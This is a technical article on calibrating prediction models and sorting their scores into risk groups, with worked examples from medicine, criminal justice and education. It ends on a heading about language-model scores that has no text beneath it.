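Net benefit includes only the harms that the cut-off implies. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) reports a positive net benefit for a model that predicts death in neurological intensive care, but nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk left hospital alive. A false prediction of death could lead doctors to give up on a patient too early, and net benefit does not count that harm. The paper therefore advises against using the cut-off to limit treatment.

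### When nobody has agreed on the costs

Developers often build risk groups before anyone has decided how to use them. Four common ways of placing the cut-offs don't account for the consequences of misclassification.

Cut-offs at multiples of the base rate suit a rare event with no established action. Dayan, Shapiro and colleagues (2021), in *Development and internal validation of a model predicting severe maternal morbidity*, used facts known by early pregnancy to predict organ damage or death around childbirth. Of 634,290 women in Ontario, 1,969 had one of these outcomes, a rate of 3.1 per 1,000. The researchers set their cut-offs at roughly 0.5, 1, 1.6 and 5 times that rate.

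| Predicted risk per 1,000 | Women | Events | Events per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low (under 1.5) | 56,029 | 72 | 1.3 |
| Low (1.5 to 3) | 403,894 | 834 | 2.1 |
| Intermediate (3 to 5) | 108,493 | 408 | 3.8 |
| High (5 to 15) | 59,339 | 485 | 8.2 |
| Very high (over 15) | 6,535 | 170 | 26.0 |

The event rate in each group falls within that group's range, but the researchers checked this on the same data they used to fit the model. "Very high" means high for a pregnant woman, and more than 97% of the women in that group had no event. By the cost rule, a cut-off of 15 per 1,000 suits an action whose benefit to a woman in danger is at least 66 times its burden on anyone else. Extra check-ups might meet that condition.

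Splitting patients into thirds by score suits a service with a fixed capacity. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Multimodal Machine Learning Predicts 90-Day Treatment Failure in Older Patients*, studied people over 65 with pelvic fractures at five Chinese hospitals. The cut-offs that split their development patients into thirds were 11.6% and 22.1%. They applied these cut-offs to 520 patients from later years. Treatment failed for 5.9% of the low group, 8.0% of the intermediate group and 32.2% of the high group.

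A team that can closely follow up a third of its patients would reach 70% of the failures by choosing the high group. But the other two groups had almost the same event rate, so the distinction between the "low" and "intermediate" labels meant little. The intermediate group's event rate of 8.0% was also below its range, although its interval, 4.8% to 12.9%, overlaps the bottom of that range.

A target predictive value suits a group whose label must mean something specific, such as "almost none of these patients will have the event". Gohel, Daidone and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating machine learning models*, predicted a second cardiac arrest in people who had survived one. They calibrated the scores, then used 846 patients to choose two cut-offs, requiring at least 99% of the low group to be free of a second arrest and at least 25% of the high group to have one.

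Only 31 of the 846 patients had a second arrest. Even if all 31 were in a high group of 124, the true event rate of such patients could be anywhere from 18% to 33%. Gohel and colleagues then applied the cut-offs to new patients, including some from another hospital where the base rate was 2.3% instead of 3.8%. The groups differed in time to a second arrest (p = 0.003). This confirms the order of the groups, but not that the 99% and 25% targets still held.

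A predictive value is also an average over a group, while the cost rule concerns a case right at the cut-off. ADNEX has a negative predictive value of 98% at its 6% cut-off, so women below the cut-off have an average risk of 2%, but a woman just below it has a risk of nearly 6%. If doctors raised the cut-off until the negative predictive value fell to 94%, the cut-off would reach 20%, and women just below it would have about a one-in-five chance of cancer.

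Developers can also look at the event rates first and draw the groups around them, which helps when raw scores are bunched at the ends of the scale. In *A multicenter validation and calibration of automated software package*, Yum, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested software for detecting blocked large arteries on brain scans of stroke patients. Few of the 796 patients had scores between 20 and 60 on the software's 100-point scale. The study fitted a logistic calibration map at six hospitals, but at a seventh, 1.33 times as many blockages occurred as the map predicted.

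Yum and colleagues therefore counted blockages in each ten-point band and merged the bands into four groups.

| Raw score | Label | Blockage rate, six hospitals | Blockage rate, seventh hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | Unlikely | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| 20 to 60 | Less likely | 16.9% | 12.5% |
| 60 to 90 | Possible | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| 90 to 100 | Suggestive | 79.8% | 90.7% |

Grouping scores this way is histogram binning with uneven bins, so it calibrates the groups but not the individual scores. The groups kept the same order at the seventh hospital, but the rate of blockages in the "unlikely" group was 6.2% there instead of 2.4%. A doctor who rules out a blockage at the lower rate might not do so at the higher one.

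| Source of the cut-offs | Does it need calibrated scores? | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of the two errors | Yes | People know which action follows and roughly what each error costs |
| Multiples of the base rate | Yes | Readers want to know who is above or below average |
| Thirds or other equal shares | No, unless the label states a risk | Staff can handle a fixed number of cases |
| Target predictive value | No, but the target may fail if the base rate changes | A group has to meet a stated promise |
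| Observed rates in bands of scores | No, the counting does the calibrating | Scores are bunched, and each group has enough events |

### Why a group can be nearly empty

A developer who fixes the cut-offs in advance may find after calibration that the top group has hardly any cases. This can be correct, because if a model separates cases poorly, its calibrated risks should all be close to the base rate.

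If the scores of cases with and without the event follow two normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.70 means that the centres of the curves are only 0.74 standard deviations apart. With a base rate of 5%, a case then has a true risk above 20% only if its score is more than 2.47 standard deviations above the centre for cases without the event. Only 0.7% of those cases and 4.2% of the cases with the event score that high, or about 0.85% of all cases. The table gives the same calculation for calibrated models with different AUCs.

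| Calibrated risk | AUC 0.70 | AUC 0.80 | AUC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 17.6% of cases | 40.3% | 62.1% |
| 2% to 5% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 16.5% |
| 5% to 10% | 27.7% | 16.9% | 9.1% |
| 10% to 20% | 8.4% | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| Over 20% | 0.85% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Share of all events in the top group | 4% | 24% | 52% |

Better predictors fill the top group with cases that belong there. A lower cut-off may also help, if it still makes sense for the action. With an AUC of 0.70, a cut-off of 10% selects about 9% of cases. If the costs do support a cut-off of 20%, an almost empty top group means the model can justify the action for very few people.

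Distorting the scores only appears to solve the problem. Giving each event a weight of 20 in training would make the weakest of these three models score about 94% of cases above 20%, but the event rate in that group would be 5.2%, barely above the base rate.

### What people hear in a word

The best evidence on how people read risk words comes from research on medicine leaflets. The European Union defines a "common" side effect as one that affects 1% to 10% of users. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials in which people read either a word like this or the matching number and then estimated the risk. People who read the word gave higher estimates, and the table shows by how much.

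| Term | Official meaning | Difference in the average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 32 percentage points |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 35 points |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 11 points |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10 points |

People who read numbers were also more satisfied with the information and more willing to take the drug. The trials measured these responses right after people read the information, mostly with imagined illnesses, so they provide little evidence about what patients do at home.

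Printing the number beside the word doesn't fully solve the problem. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, describe a trial in which 339 people read about a cancer drug. Those who saw both the word and the number gave higher estimates for every side effect than those who saw only the number, though only four of the differences were statistically significant.

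The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *Risk communication in clinical trials* asked participants to choose a word for a side effect that affects 1 person in 200. The official word, "uncommon", was chosen by 29%, while 45% chose "common".

People also disagree about what the labels mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), a Scottish study, people took "possible", "likely" and "very likely" to mean 35%, 59% and 79% on average, but individual answers covered almost the whole percentage scale.

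These studies did not test what people take "high risk" to mean when it describes a group with a 5% to 10% event rate, as it does in the dosing-error study. But if many readers take "common" to mean a one-in-three chance, they may well take "high risk" to mean much more than 10%.

### "High risk" in court

American courts use risk labels when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. In Cook County, Illinois, 99% of the defendants whom the local tool marked as high risk for pretrial violence did not go on to commit any, according to The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*. The group may still have had a higher rate of violence than other defendants, and a label based on rank means no more than that. A judge would be badly wrong to expect most people in the high-risk group to be violent.

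In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) tested how court staff use risk labels. They asked 309 people, mostly probation officers with some judges, to read about a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The researchers varied the boy's race and his risk level, which was low, moderate, high or very high. Participants estimated his chance of reoffending within a year and said how likely they were to order or recommend placing him away from home.

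People gave higher estimates when the risk label was higher, and those who gave higher estimates were more likely to favour placement. The label by itself did not significantly predict placement. McPhee and colleagues conclude that staff acted on their own interpretation of the categories. The analysis excluded many people who failed a check on basic facts, including 123 who failed the question about the boy's risk level, so the label may influence busy staff even less.

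The evidence on race is mixed. The boy's race did not change the results in that experiment, but in *Pretrial risk assessment, risk communication, and racial bias*, 246 people who work on pretrial decisions read similar invented cases and responded differently by race. They recommended conditions on release more often for high-risk than for low-risk defendants when the defendants were white, but not when they were Black.

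The Intercept (2020) describes a 2019 study of real decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode "moderate" scores to impose cash bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones. One interviewee said judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants but higher risk for Black defendants. An experiment can better isolate the effect of race, since real cases differ in other ways too, but people may decide more carefully in an experiment than in a crowded court.

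### Numbers have their own problems

Replacing the words with percentages would remove one source of confusion, but people misread numbers too. In the leaflet trials, only 9% to 50% of those who had read the number reported it correctly. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026) reports that patients often see a fracture risk of 20% or more as low or intermediate, so misreading a risk doesn't always make people more alarmed. In the study of 246 court workers, release recommendations did not depend on whether the risk appeared as a probability or a frequency, or as a chance of success or of failure.

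Professionals who have tried percentages tend to like them. In *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS* (2026), a small study of a suicide risk tool, 11 clinicians (73%) preferred percentages to labels, and some called the labels misleading. Clinicians also asked for guidance on which percentages should worry them, which would reintroduce cut-offs.

### The case for and against categories

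The strongest reason to keep categories is that most decisions are categorical. A lender approves, reviews or declines an account, and Oliveira describes each band as a decision category with an action attached. Wynants and colleagues, who generally favour continuous risks, accept groups for emergencies, when there is no time to discuss what a 17% risk means. People also sort risks into categories themselves, which gives developers a further reason to define the categories. *How do women at increased breast cancer risk perceive and decide between*, a review of interview studies, found that most women described their own cancer risk with labels, which were generally realistic.

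The main objection to risk groups is that people with quite different risks get the same label. The loss of information is worst when discrimination is weak, because cases with and without the event then overlap across most of the scale. The loss also matters when people can reasonably make different choices. Wynants and colleagues give the example of couples with fertility problems, for whom an estimate of their own chance of pregnancy is more useful than a label.

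Cut-offs also create jumps, because people with almost the same risk get different treatment. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025), Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues looked for such jumps in the death rates of hospital patients. They fitted models that add up a separate curve for each measurement, then searched the curves for breaks and reversals.

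In intensive care records from one hospital, the risk of death rose with creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, up to about 3.5 mg/dL and then fell. Two widely used severity scores have a cut-off at 3.5. Patients with very high creatinine received more kidney replacement therapy, and Lengerich and colleagues suggest that patients just below the cut-off might benefit from the treatment that those above it receive. Another possible explanation for the fall in risk is that many patients with very high creatinine have long-standing kidney disease, which may be less dangerous than sudden kidney failure.

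Jumps of this kind are more a reason to choose cut-offs well than to abandon them. At a cut-off of C/(C + B), acting and waiting do equal harm, so a person just on the wrong side loses little. With the ADNEX figures for harm, a woman with a 5% risk has a 4.8% chance of severe harm without an operation and a 5.5% chance with one. A cut-off of 31% would leave a woman with a 30% risk without an operation, giving her a 28.5% chance of severe harm instead of 8%.

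### A common scale for criminal risk tools

A further problem in criminal justice is that each tool defines its labels in its own way. *Improving Our Risk Communication* (Blais, Babchishin and Hanson, 2021) cites a comparison of five tools for predicting sexual reoffending. Fewer than 5% of the 468 people assessed ranked as high risk on all five or as low risk on all five.

The Justice Center of the US Council of State Governments proposed five numbered levels that any tool could use. It defined them by the chance of a new conviction within two years, which is under 5% at Level I and at least 85% at Level V. Each level also has a description of the person's likely problems and a suggested response. At Level III, for example, people have several problems linked to crime and should receive 100 to 200 hours of treatment, which is expected to bring them down to Level II.

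A given level has the same stated reoffending rate whichever tool assigns it, which answers the complaint that labels are arbitrary. It also makes calibration essential. A tool's developers need data on 500 to 1,000 people, at least 100 of them reoffenders, to work out which scores belong to which level. In earlier work that Blais and colleagues cite, two related tools agreed with each other more often under the new levels than under their original categories.

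The researchers tested a short tool, BARR-2002R, on data from 2,390 men with a history of sexual offences. Its scores fitted four of the levels, but none reached Level V. This may be because so few people have a risk that high. The normal-curve calculation gives only about 1 person in 700 a risk of 85% or more, based on the tool's AUC of 0.76 and the 21.6% reconviction rate that the researchers used to anchor the middle level. Earlier researchers who found Level V empty for other tools divided Level IV in two, which kept five groups without overstating anyone's risk.

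The descriptions were less accurate than the rates. In a second test with 1,081 men, those at Level I had more problems linked to crime than the description allows. The tool counts age and past offences, so it can rate a man as low risk without measuring whether he has a job or a drug problem. A judge who relied on the full description of Level I would be right about the man's chance of reconviction but could be wrong about the help he needs.

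## Do the groups hold for subgroups, new places and later years?

A risk group can have exactly the event rate on its label even though that rate is wrong for everyone in it. In *Beyond Calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a set of people a 60% risk of cancer. Overall, 60% of them have cancer, but the rate is 100% in one subgroup and 20% in another. If the two subgroups are equally large, each person's score is 40 percentage points away from the rate in their subgroup.

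### Grouping loss

The name for this error is grouping loss. For the Brier score it is

grouping loss = E[(Q − C)²],

where Q is a case's true risk given all its recorded features, and C is the event rate among all cases with the same score. In the cancer example the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16. The model's Brier score is 0.24, and the other 0.08 is uncertainty about who in the 20% subgroup has cancer. Miscalibration adds nothing.

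No calibration map can reduce grouping loss, because a map gives all cases with the same score the same new score. Only a model that separates the subgroups can reduce it.

Nobody observes Q, but an analyst can still work out a minimum for the grouping loss by taking cases with nearly the same score, splitting them into regions by features such as age and tumour size, and computing the event rate in each region. If the cases all score 70%, and the event rate is 60% in one half and 80% in the other, the grouping loss is at least 0.1² = 0.01. It is higher if risks also vary within each half.

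Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract two sources of inflation from this estimate. Small regions have different event rates by chance even when their true risks are equal. Analysts also have to pool cases with slightly different scores, so part of the gap between regions may come from differences in score. With these corrections, they found grouping loss in pretrained image and text networks, notably on data unlike the training data.

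A calibrated model can also be too coarse. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough*, grew decision trees on simulated cases with known risks. The smallest tree had five leaves, so it could give only five different scores. They advise developers to choose settings that make the spread of the scores match the spread of the true risks. With real data nobody knows that spread, so developers have to assume one, and the quality of the advice depends on how accurate that assumption is.

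### Calibration within groups and multicalibration

Analysts usually check a few subgroups that they name in advance, such as men and women. A model has "calibration within groups" if

P(event | score = s, subgroup = d) = s for every score s and every subgroup d.

The "groups" in this term are kinds of people or cases, not risk groups. A weaker version requires only that the event rate at each score be the same in every subgroup, even if that rate differs from the score.

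Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires scores to be calibrated within every subgroup that an efficient computation can pick out from the data, such as women over 60 with diabetes. This is much stricter than calibration overall but does not require the right risk for every individual.

Checking whether the risk groups hold for subgroups takes a lot of data. With 20 yes-or-no features, an analyst can form 9,120 subgroups by fixing the values of three features. In a test set with 300 events, many of these subgroups would contain few or no events.

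### Trial size in the dosing-error study

Hêche and colleagues split their test trials by size and by stage of drug development. The table gives events, trials and event rates by size for the calibrated combined model.

| Participants | All trials | Low (under 2%) | Moderate (2% to 5%) | High (5% to 10%) | Very high (10% or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 37 of 3,030 (1.2%) | 16 of 2,535 (0.6%) | 5 of 328 (1.5%) | 8 of 124 (6.5%) | 8 of 43 (18.6%) |
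| 51 to 200 | 88 of 1,988 (4.4%) | 4 of 912 (0.4%) | 13 of 421 (3.1%) | 32 of 354 (9.0%) | 39 of 301 (13.0%) |
| 201 to 500 | 84 of 764 (11.0%) | 2 of 92 (2.2%) | 8 of 149 (5.4%) | 13 of 191 (6.8%) | 61 of 332 (18.4%) |
| Over 500 | 101 of 536 (18.8%) | 0 of 8 (0.0%) | 0 of 50 (0.0%) | 5 of 69 (7.2%) | 96 of 409 (23.5%) |

The base rate is 15 times as high in the largest trials as in the smallest. This is unsurprising, because a single reported error is usually enough to count as the event. The labels account for most of this difference. For example, every rate in the "high" column lies between 5% and 10%.

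The "moderate" label looks less reliable. Its event rate was 1.5% in trials with up to 50 participants and 5.4% in trials with 201 to 500, both outside the stated range. If the two sizes had the same true rate, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. But these two sizes have the most striking gap among those with any events, and picking them afterwards makes the result look stronger than it is. A test across all four sizes gives a p-value of 0.06, and the intervals around the two rates (0.7% to 3.5% and 2.7% to 10.2%) both overlap the label's range, so the gap could well be due to chance.

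Among trials labelled "very high", the event rate was 13.0% in those with 51 to 200 participants and 23.5% in those with more than 500, a gap that chance does not easily explain (p = 0.0004, or 0.006 across all four sizes). Both rates fit the label, which covers everything from 10% up. The gap doesn't prove miscalibration, because the large trials may have had higher scores within this open-ended group. A table of mean predicted risks by trial size would settle the question, but Hêche and colleagues don't give one.

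Stage of development made little difference. The "very high" rate was 18.0% in early trials, 16.6% in middle-stage trials and 19.9% in late ones.

The labels are also of little use to a sponsor that runs only large trials. In the size table, 76% of trials with more than 500 participants were labelled "very high", and these had an event rate not much above the 18.8% for all trials of that size. Such a sponsor would need further cut-offs, perhaps at 20% and 30%.

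### What does a calibrated score tell one person?

Many writers on fairness defend calibration within groups by saying that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that if a score of 20% corresponded to different event rates in two groups, readers would have to believe different things about two people with that score depending on their group. Pleiss and colleagues argue that if judges learn that a tool is miscalibrated by race, they have a reason to consider race when they read its scores.

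Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration within groups cannot establish an individual's risk. Suppose a tool gives a 30-year-old woman a score of 20%. Among women with that score, 20% have the event, so the tool is calibrated for women. Among people under 35 with that score, 10% have it. She belongs to both groups, and the statistics don't show which rate applies to her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which goes back to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach.

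Hu argues that adding the words "on average" doesn't help, because it still assumes that sex is the right group for judging the woman's score. A model also can't be calibrated in every group unless it predicts perfectly, because one can always define a group that contains only the people it got wrong, and its scores will be miscalibrated in that group.

A defender of calibration could fairly reply to the argument about perfect prediction that nobody can identify that last group in advance, and that multicalibration covers the groups people can identify. That reply doesn't help the woman in the example, because most tools are checked for only a handful of groups. Hu's argument shows that calibration by race or sex doesn't settle what a score means for an individual. Such calibration is still useful, because when a known group has a different event rate at the same score, people who rely on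 the label will make predictable mistakes about that group, which the developers can correct.

### Equal calibration or equal error rates

Fairness can also mean that a tool makes errors equally often in each group, which usually conflicts with calibration. Suppose a tool gives everyone a risk of either 10% or 60%, is calibrated in both towns where judges use it, and flags everyone at 60%.

| | Town A | Town B |
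|---|---|---|
| People at 60% | 200 (120 events) | 600 (360 events) |
| People at 10% | 800 (80 events) | 400 (40 events) |
| Base rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people with the event who are flagged | 60% | 90% |
| Share of people without the event who are flagged | 10% | 40% |

A person in town B who would not have had the event is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in town A, although a score of 60% is equally accurate in both. Setting a higher cut-off for town B could narrow the gap, but people with the same risk would then get different treatment. In *Inherent trade-offs in the fair determination of risk scores* (2017), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved the general result that, unless two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, a score calibrated in both groups cannot have the same average in both for people with the event and also for people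 without it.

The electrocardiogram model that detects weak hearts has nearly equal error rates for men and women, but the event rates among the patients it flags differ. It found 81.4% of affected men and 81.0% of affected women, and it correctly cleared 79.1% of healthy men and 82.8% of healthy women. However, 11.3% of the men had the condition, compared with 6.1% of the women. Based on the figures that Ozek and colleagues report, about 33% of the flagged men and about 23% of the flagged women were affected. The flagged patients are also a risk group, and the group's event rate depends on its mix of men and women.

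### How a changed base rate shifts every group

The same thing happens when a model moves to a new place. Assume that cases with the event get the same spread of scores in both places, and so do cases without it, so that only the base rate differs. Then a case's true odds in the new place are

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds).

A model calibrated where the base rate is 5% would have these true risks elsewhere:

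| Label | Stated risk | True risk if the base rate is 2% | True risk if the base rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | under 2% | under 0.8% | under 4.1% |
| Moderate | 2% to 5% | 0.8% to 2.0% | 4.1% to 10% |
| High | 5% to 10% | 2.0% to 4.1% | 10% to 19% |
| Very high | 10% or more | 4.1% or more | 19% or more |

Every label is wrong in both new places, but the ranking is as good as before. Adding the logarithm of the ratio of new to old base odds to the intercept corrects the labels. For the move from 5% to 10%, this adds 0.75. The correction requires only the new base rate, not a new set of cases with outcomes. In the dosing-error study, the trials used for testing finished later than those used for calibration, but the base rate rose only from 4.5% to 4.9%. That multiplies the odds by 1.09, which is too little to move any group out of its range.

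The correction makes predictions worse when the base rate differs for reasons the model already takes into account. If a town has more heart disease because its residents are older, and the model uses age, the model's average prediction will already be higher there. Multiplying the odds as well would count age twice. The useful comparison is therefore between the observed event rate and the average predicted risk in the new place, not between the two base rates.

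### Three models in new places

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease (CKD) on 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had it. All five had an AUC of 1.00 on test patients from the same hospital, and after calibration their expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.000 and 0.022. Eniolade then applied them to 97 hospital patients in Boston, 23 of whom (23.7%) had CKD. The AUC fell to 0.48 to 0.58, and the ECE rose to 0.68 to 0.76.

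If only the base rate had differed, a score of 90% would have meant a risk of about 63% in Boston, by the formula above, and one new intercept would have fixed the models. Their actual error was much larger. An ECE of 0.76 results from giving practically all 97 patients a risk near 100% when 74 of them are healthy. Because the models ranked patients no better than chance, the best any order-preserving correction can do is give everyone a risk of about 24%, which puts all the patients in one risk group.

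Eniolade describes the Boston data as a stress test rather than a proper validation. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing there, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from India. The missing inputs can't fully explain why the models ranked Boston patients poorly. Eniolade identified kidney disease in Boston from a formula based mainly on creatinine, which the models also had as an input, so a working model should have ranked these patients well.

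Calibration may have caused some of the poor performance. Four of the five models used isotonic regression fitted to only 60 patients, which may have given many cases the same predicted probability of 100%. But the fifth model had no calibration map and did no better, with an AUC of 0.477. A mismatch between the two hospitals' measurements is another possible cause.

The electrocardiogram model stayed well calibrated at new sites. Ozek and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to 3,295 patients from the seven sites that had supplied the training data, then applied it unchanged at three other sites. The calibration slope was 0.99 and the intercept 0.02, both almost ideal. This was a fairly easy test, because the new sites belonged to the same three health systems as the original seven, all the inputs were available, and the base rates were nearly identical (8.71% and 8.72%).

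Ozek and colleagues estimate that 3% to 6% of the general population has the condition. If a screening programme used the model where 4% of people had it, and nothing else changed, a calibrated risk of 10% would correspond to an actual risk of about 4.6%.

*Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (Schwerter, Sabel and colleagues, 2026) covers a case between these extremes. It uses students' activity on learning websites to predict who would fail or barely pass an exam in three computer science courses at two German universities. At the first university, 62% of students in one course and 56% in the other failed or barely passed, compared with 14% at the second university.

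Models trained on the 56% course and corrected with Platt scaling stayed close to calibrated in the other course at the same university. At the second university they overestimated risk, even after Platt scaling. The formula predicts this, since a risk of 50% at the first university would correspond to 11% at the second. Setting the cut-off to match the local share of at-risk students made the classifications much better, but Schwerter and colleagues point out that this assumes teachers know the share at the start of term.

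Ranking also got worse between universities, where the predictions were often close to random. Students at the first university earned bonus points for exercises, while those at the second needed points to be allowed to sit the exam, so the same online behaviour may have meant different things. The second course also had no data on clicks on slides or forum posts, and only about 21 of its 148 students were at risk, too few for precise measurements.

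### The American heart-risk equations

The Pooled Cohort Equations, the 2013 calculator behind American advice on statins, are a prominent example of a model that stopped fitting its population. They came from five research studies with about 25,000 people. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (2026) puts their overestimate of ten-year risk at 40% to 80%. Their replacement, PREVENT, appeared in 2023 and draws on data from more than 3 million adults.

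Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, calculated what would happen if doctors switched equations and kept the old cut-offs of 5%, 7.5% and 20%. They used nationally representative US health surveys of 7,765 people. The mean predicted risk fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. Of adults aged 40 to 79 with no earlier heart attack, stroke or heart failure, 53.0% would have moved to a lower risk category and 0.41% to a higher one. About 14.3 million fewer people would have been taking statins or advised to take them. Over ten years, the change in statin and blood pressure treatment could have led to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes.

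The effect was similar in a real clinic population. Among 36,430 Vanderbilt patients not on statins, using PREVENT with the old cut-off reduced the number who qualified for them by 78.2%, according to *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*.

The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) adopted PREVENT in March with new cut-offs, which Khan and Eaton summarise in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. Risk under 3% is low, and the main advice is a healthy lifestyle. Risk from 3% to 5% is borderline, and doctors should consider a statin after discussing it with the patient. Risk from 5% to 10% is intermediate and calls for a statin of at least moderate intensity. Risk of 10% or more is high and calls for a high-intensity statin.

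*Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) tested both schemes on 6,098 people who joined a heart study between 2000 and 2002. Over a median follow-up of ten years, 366 of them had a heart attack, had a stroke or died of heart disease. The event rates below come from the paper's counts.

| Label | Old equations, old range | People | Event rate | PREVENT, new range | People | Event rate |
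|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | under 5% | 1,994 | 1.5% | under 3% | 1,935 | 1.3% |
| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 740 | 3.1% | 3% to 5% | 1,090 | 3.7% |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 2,080 | 7.2% | 5% to 10% | 1,743 | 7.5% |
| High | 20% or more | 1,284 | 12.8% | 10% or more | 1,330 | 12.7% |

In this cohort, PREVENT mostly gave accurate risk ranges to groups that doctors already had. With the old equations, the event rates of three of the four groups fell outside their stated ranges, while with PREVENT all four fall inside. The event rates are almost the same as before. Ranking didn't improve either. The C-statistic, a version of the AUC for outcomes over time, was 0.730 for the old equations and 0.727 for PREVENT.

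Still, 29.4% of people changed category, 16.4% downwards and 13.1% upwards. Of the 506 people who lost a statin recommendation, 25 (4.9%) had an event, compared with 12 (5.6%) of the 215 who gained one. These rates are too close to tell apart, so the changes did little to direct statins to people at higher risk.

Lowering the cut-off for firmly recommending statins to 5% hardly lowers the real risk at which doctors treat people, because the old equations overestimated risk. In this cohort the number of events was 0.50 to 0.64 times what those equations predicted, so a calculated 7.5% meant a real risk of roughly 4% to 5%. The medical information service epocrates, in *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026), equates the old 7.5% with a PREVENT risk of about 3%, the point at which doctors may now start to consider a statin.

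Statin use makes the old equations (PCE) harder to judge. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* compares both calculators' predictions with outcomes in patients who did and did not take statins. Among those who took none, PREVENT underestimated risk, and the old equations came closer in all but the riskiest tenth. Someone deciding whether to start a statin wants to know their risk without it. A model fitted to a population in which many people take statins gives a lower estimate, and part of the old equations' apparent overestimate may be heart attacks that statins prevented. But people who never take statins differ from those who do, so their event rate is also an imperfect measure of untreated risk.

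PREVENT also has a large grouping loss that a calcium scan can reveal. Among people PREVENT put in the low group, Saldivar Murphy and colleagues found an event rate of 0.9% in those with no calcium in their heart arteries and 7.0% in those with a calcium score of 100 or more. The interval for the 7.0% is wide (3.8% to 12.4%), but all of it is above the group's 3% limit. Khan and Eaton recommend calcium scans mainly for people at borderline or intermediate risk, so most people in the low group who have calcium deposits won't find out this way.

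### Updating a model

When a model's groups fail in a new place or a later year, analysts can start with the smallest change that might work and make larger changes only if the data show they are needed.

1. Check that the inputs have the same units and meaning as in the original data and that staff record the event in the same way. No correction to the scores can repair a mismatch like the one that probably occurred in Boston.
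2. Measure the AUC on local cases. If it is close to 0.5, skip the next two steps, because recalibration can't restore a lost ranking.
3. Change the intercept. This is enough when the ratio of observed to predicted events is similar in every risk group.
4. Change the slope as well if the ratio rises or falls steadily from the low group to the high one.
5. Refit the model, with new predictors if possible, when its ranking is poor or when some subgroups have clearly different event rates at the same score. This needs far more events than the other steps, and the refitted model will need calibrating too.

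The old heart equations would probably have needed only the third step in the cohort above, because their ratio was between 0.50 and 0.64 in all four categories and they ranked people as well as PREVENT did. Building PREVENT had the added benefit of covering people in their thirties.

A subgroup whose gap differs from the rest can have a separate intercept if it has enough events to estimate one. With few events, the estimate is mostly noise and the shared intercept is safer. In the dosing-error study, a separate intercept for the 149 "moderate" trials with 201 to 500 participants would be estimated from eight events.

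### Monitoring after an update

Staff can spot some problems before any outcomes are known by tracking each risk group's share of cases, the average score and the share of missing inputs every month. In the dosing-error study, 17% of the test trials were "very high". A jump to 30% would mean that either the trials had become riskier or something had gone wrong with the data. The failure in Boston would have been obvious on the first day, because nearly every patient was given a risk close to 100%.

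Once outcomes are known, the main measure is the ratio of observed to predicted events in each group. About 200 expected events are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in risk. At the base rate in the dosing-error study, a sponsor that runs 100 trials a year would expect about five events a year and would need 40 years to reach 200. Only an organisation that pools many sponsors' trials, such as a registry, could monitor such a model in a reasonable time.

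A fixed limit on calibration error can be misleading. Eniolade's proposed checklist for deciding whether a model is ready for use includes an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 0.10 on outside data. If 5% of cases have the event, a model that gives everybody a risk of zero has an ECE of 0.05 and passes that item.

Acting on the labels also changes the outcomes that the monitoring relies on. If reviewers correct the protocols of "very high" trials and prevent dosing errors, the event rate in that group falls, and the model appears to overestimate risk. If an analyst then lowered the scores, those trials would leave the group, the reviews would stop and the errors would return. Staff can avoid this by recording which trials they reviewed and judging calibration on the others. If they act on every case in a group, they would have to leave out a small random sample, which is acceptable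 for a paperwork review but not for a treatment known to save lives.

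## Can scores from language models and safety filters be sorted into risk groups?

A language model can score cases it was not trained to score. An analyst describes a patient or borrower in words and asks how likely the event is, without supplying any past outcomes. Because every population is new to the language model, its scores need the same checks as those of a model used at a new hospital.

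### How a language model gives a score

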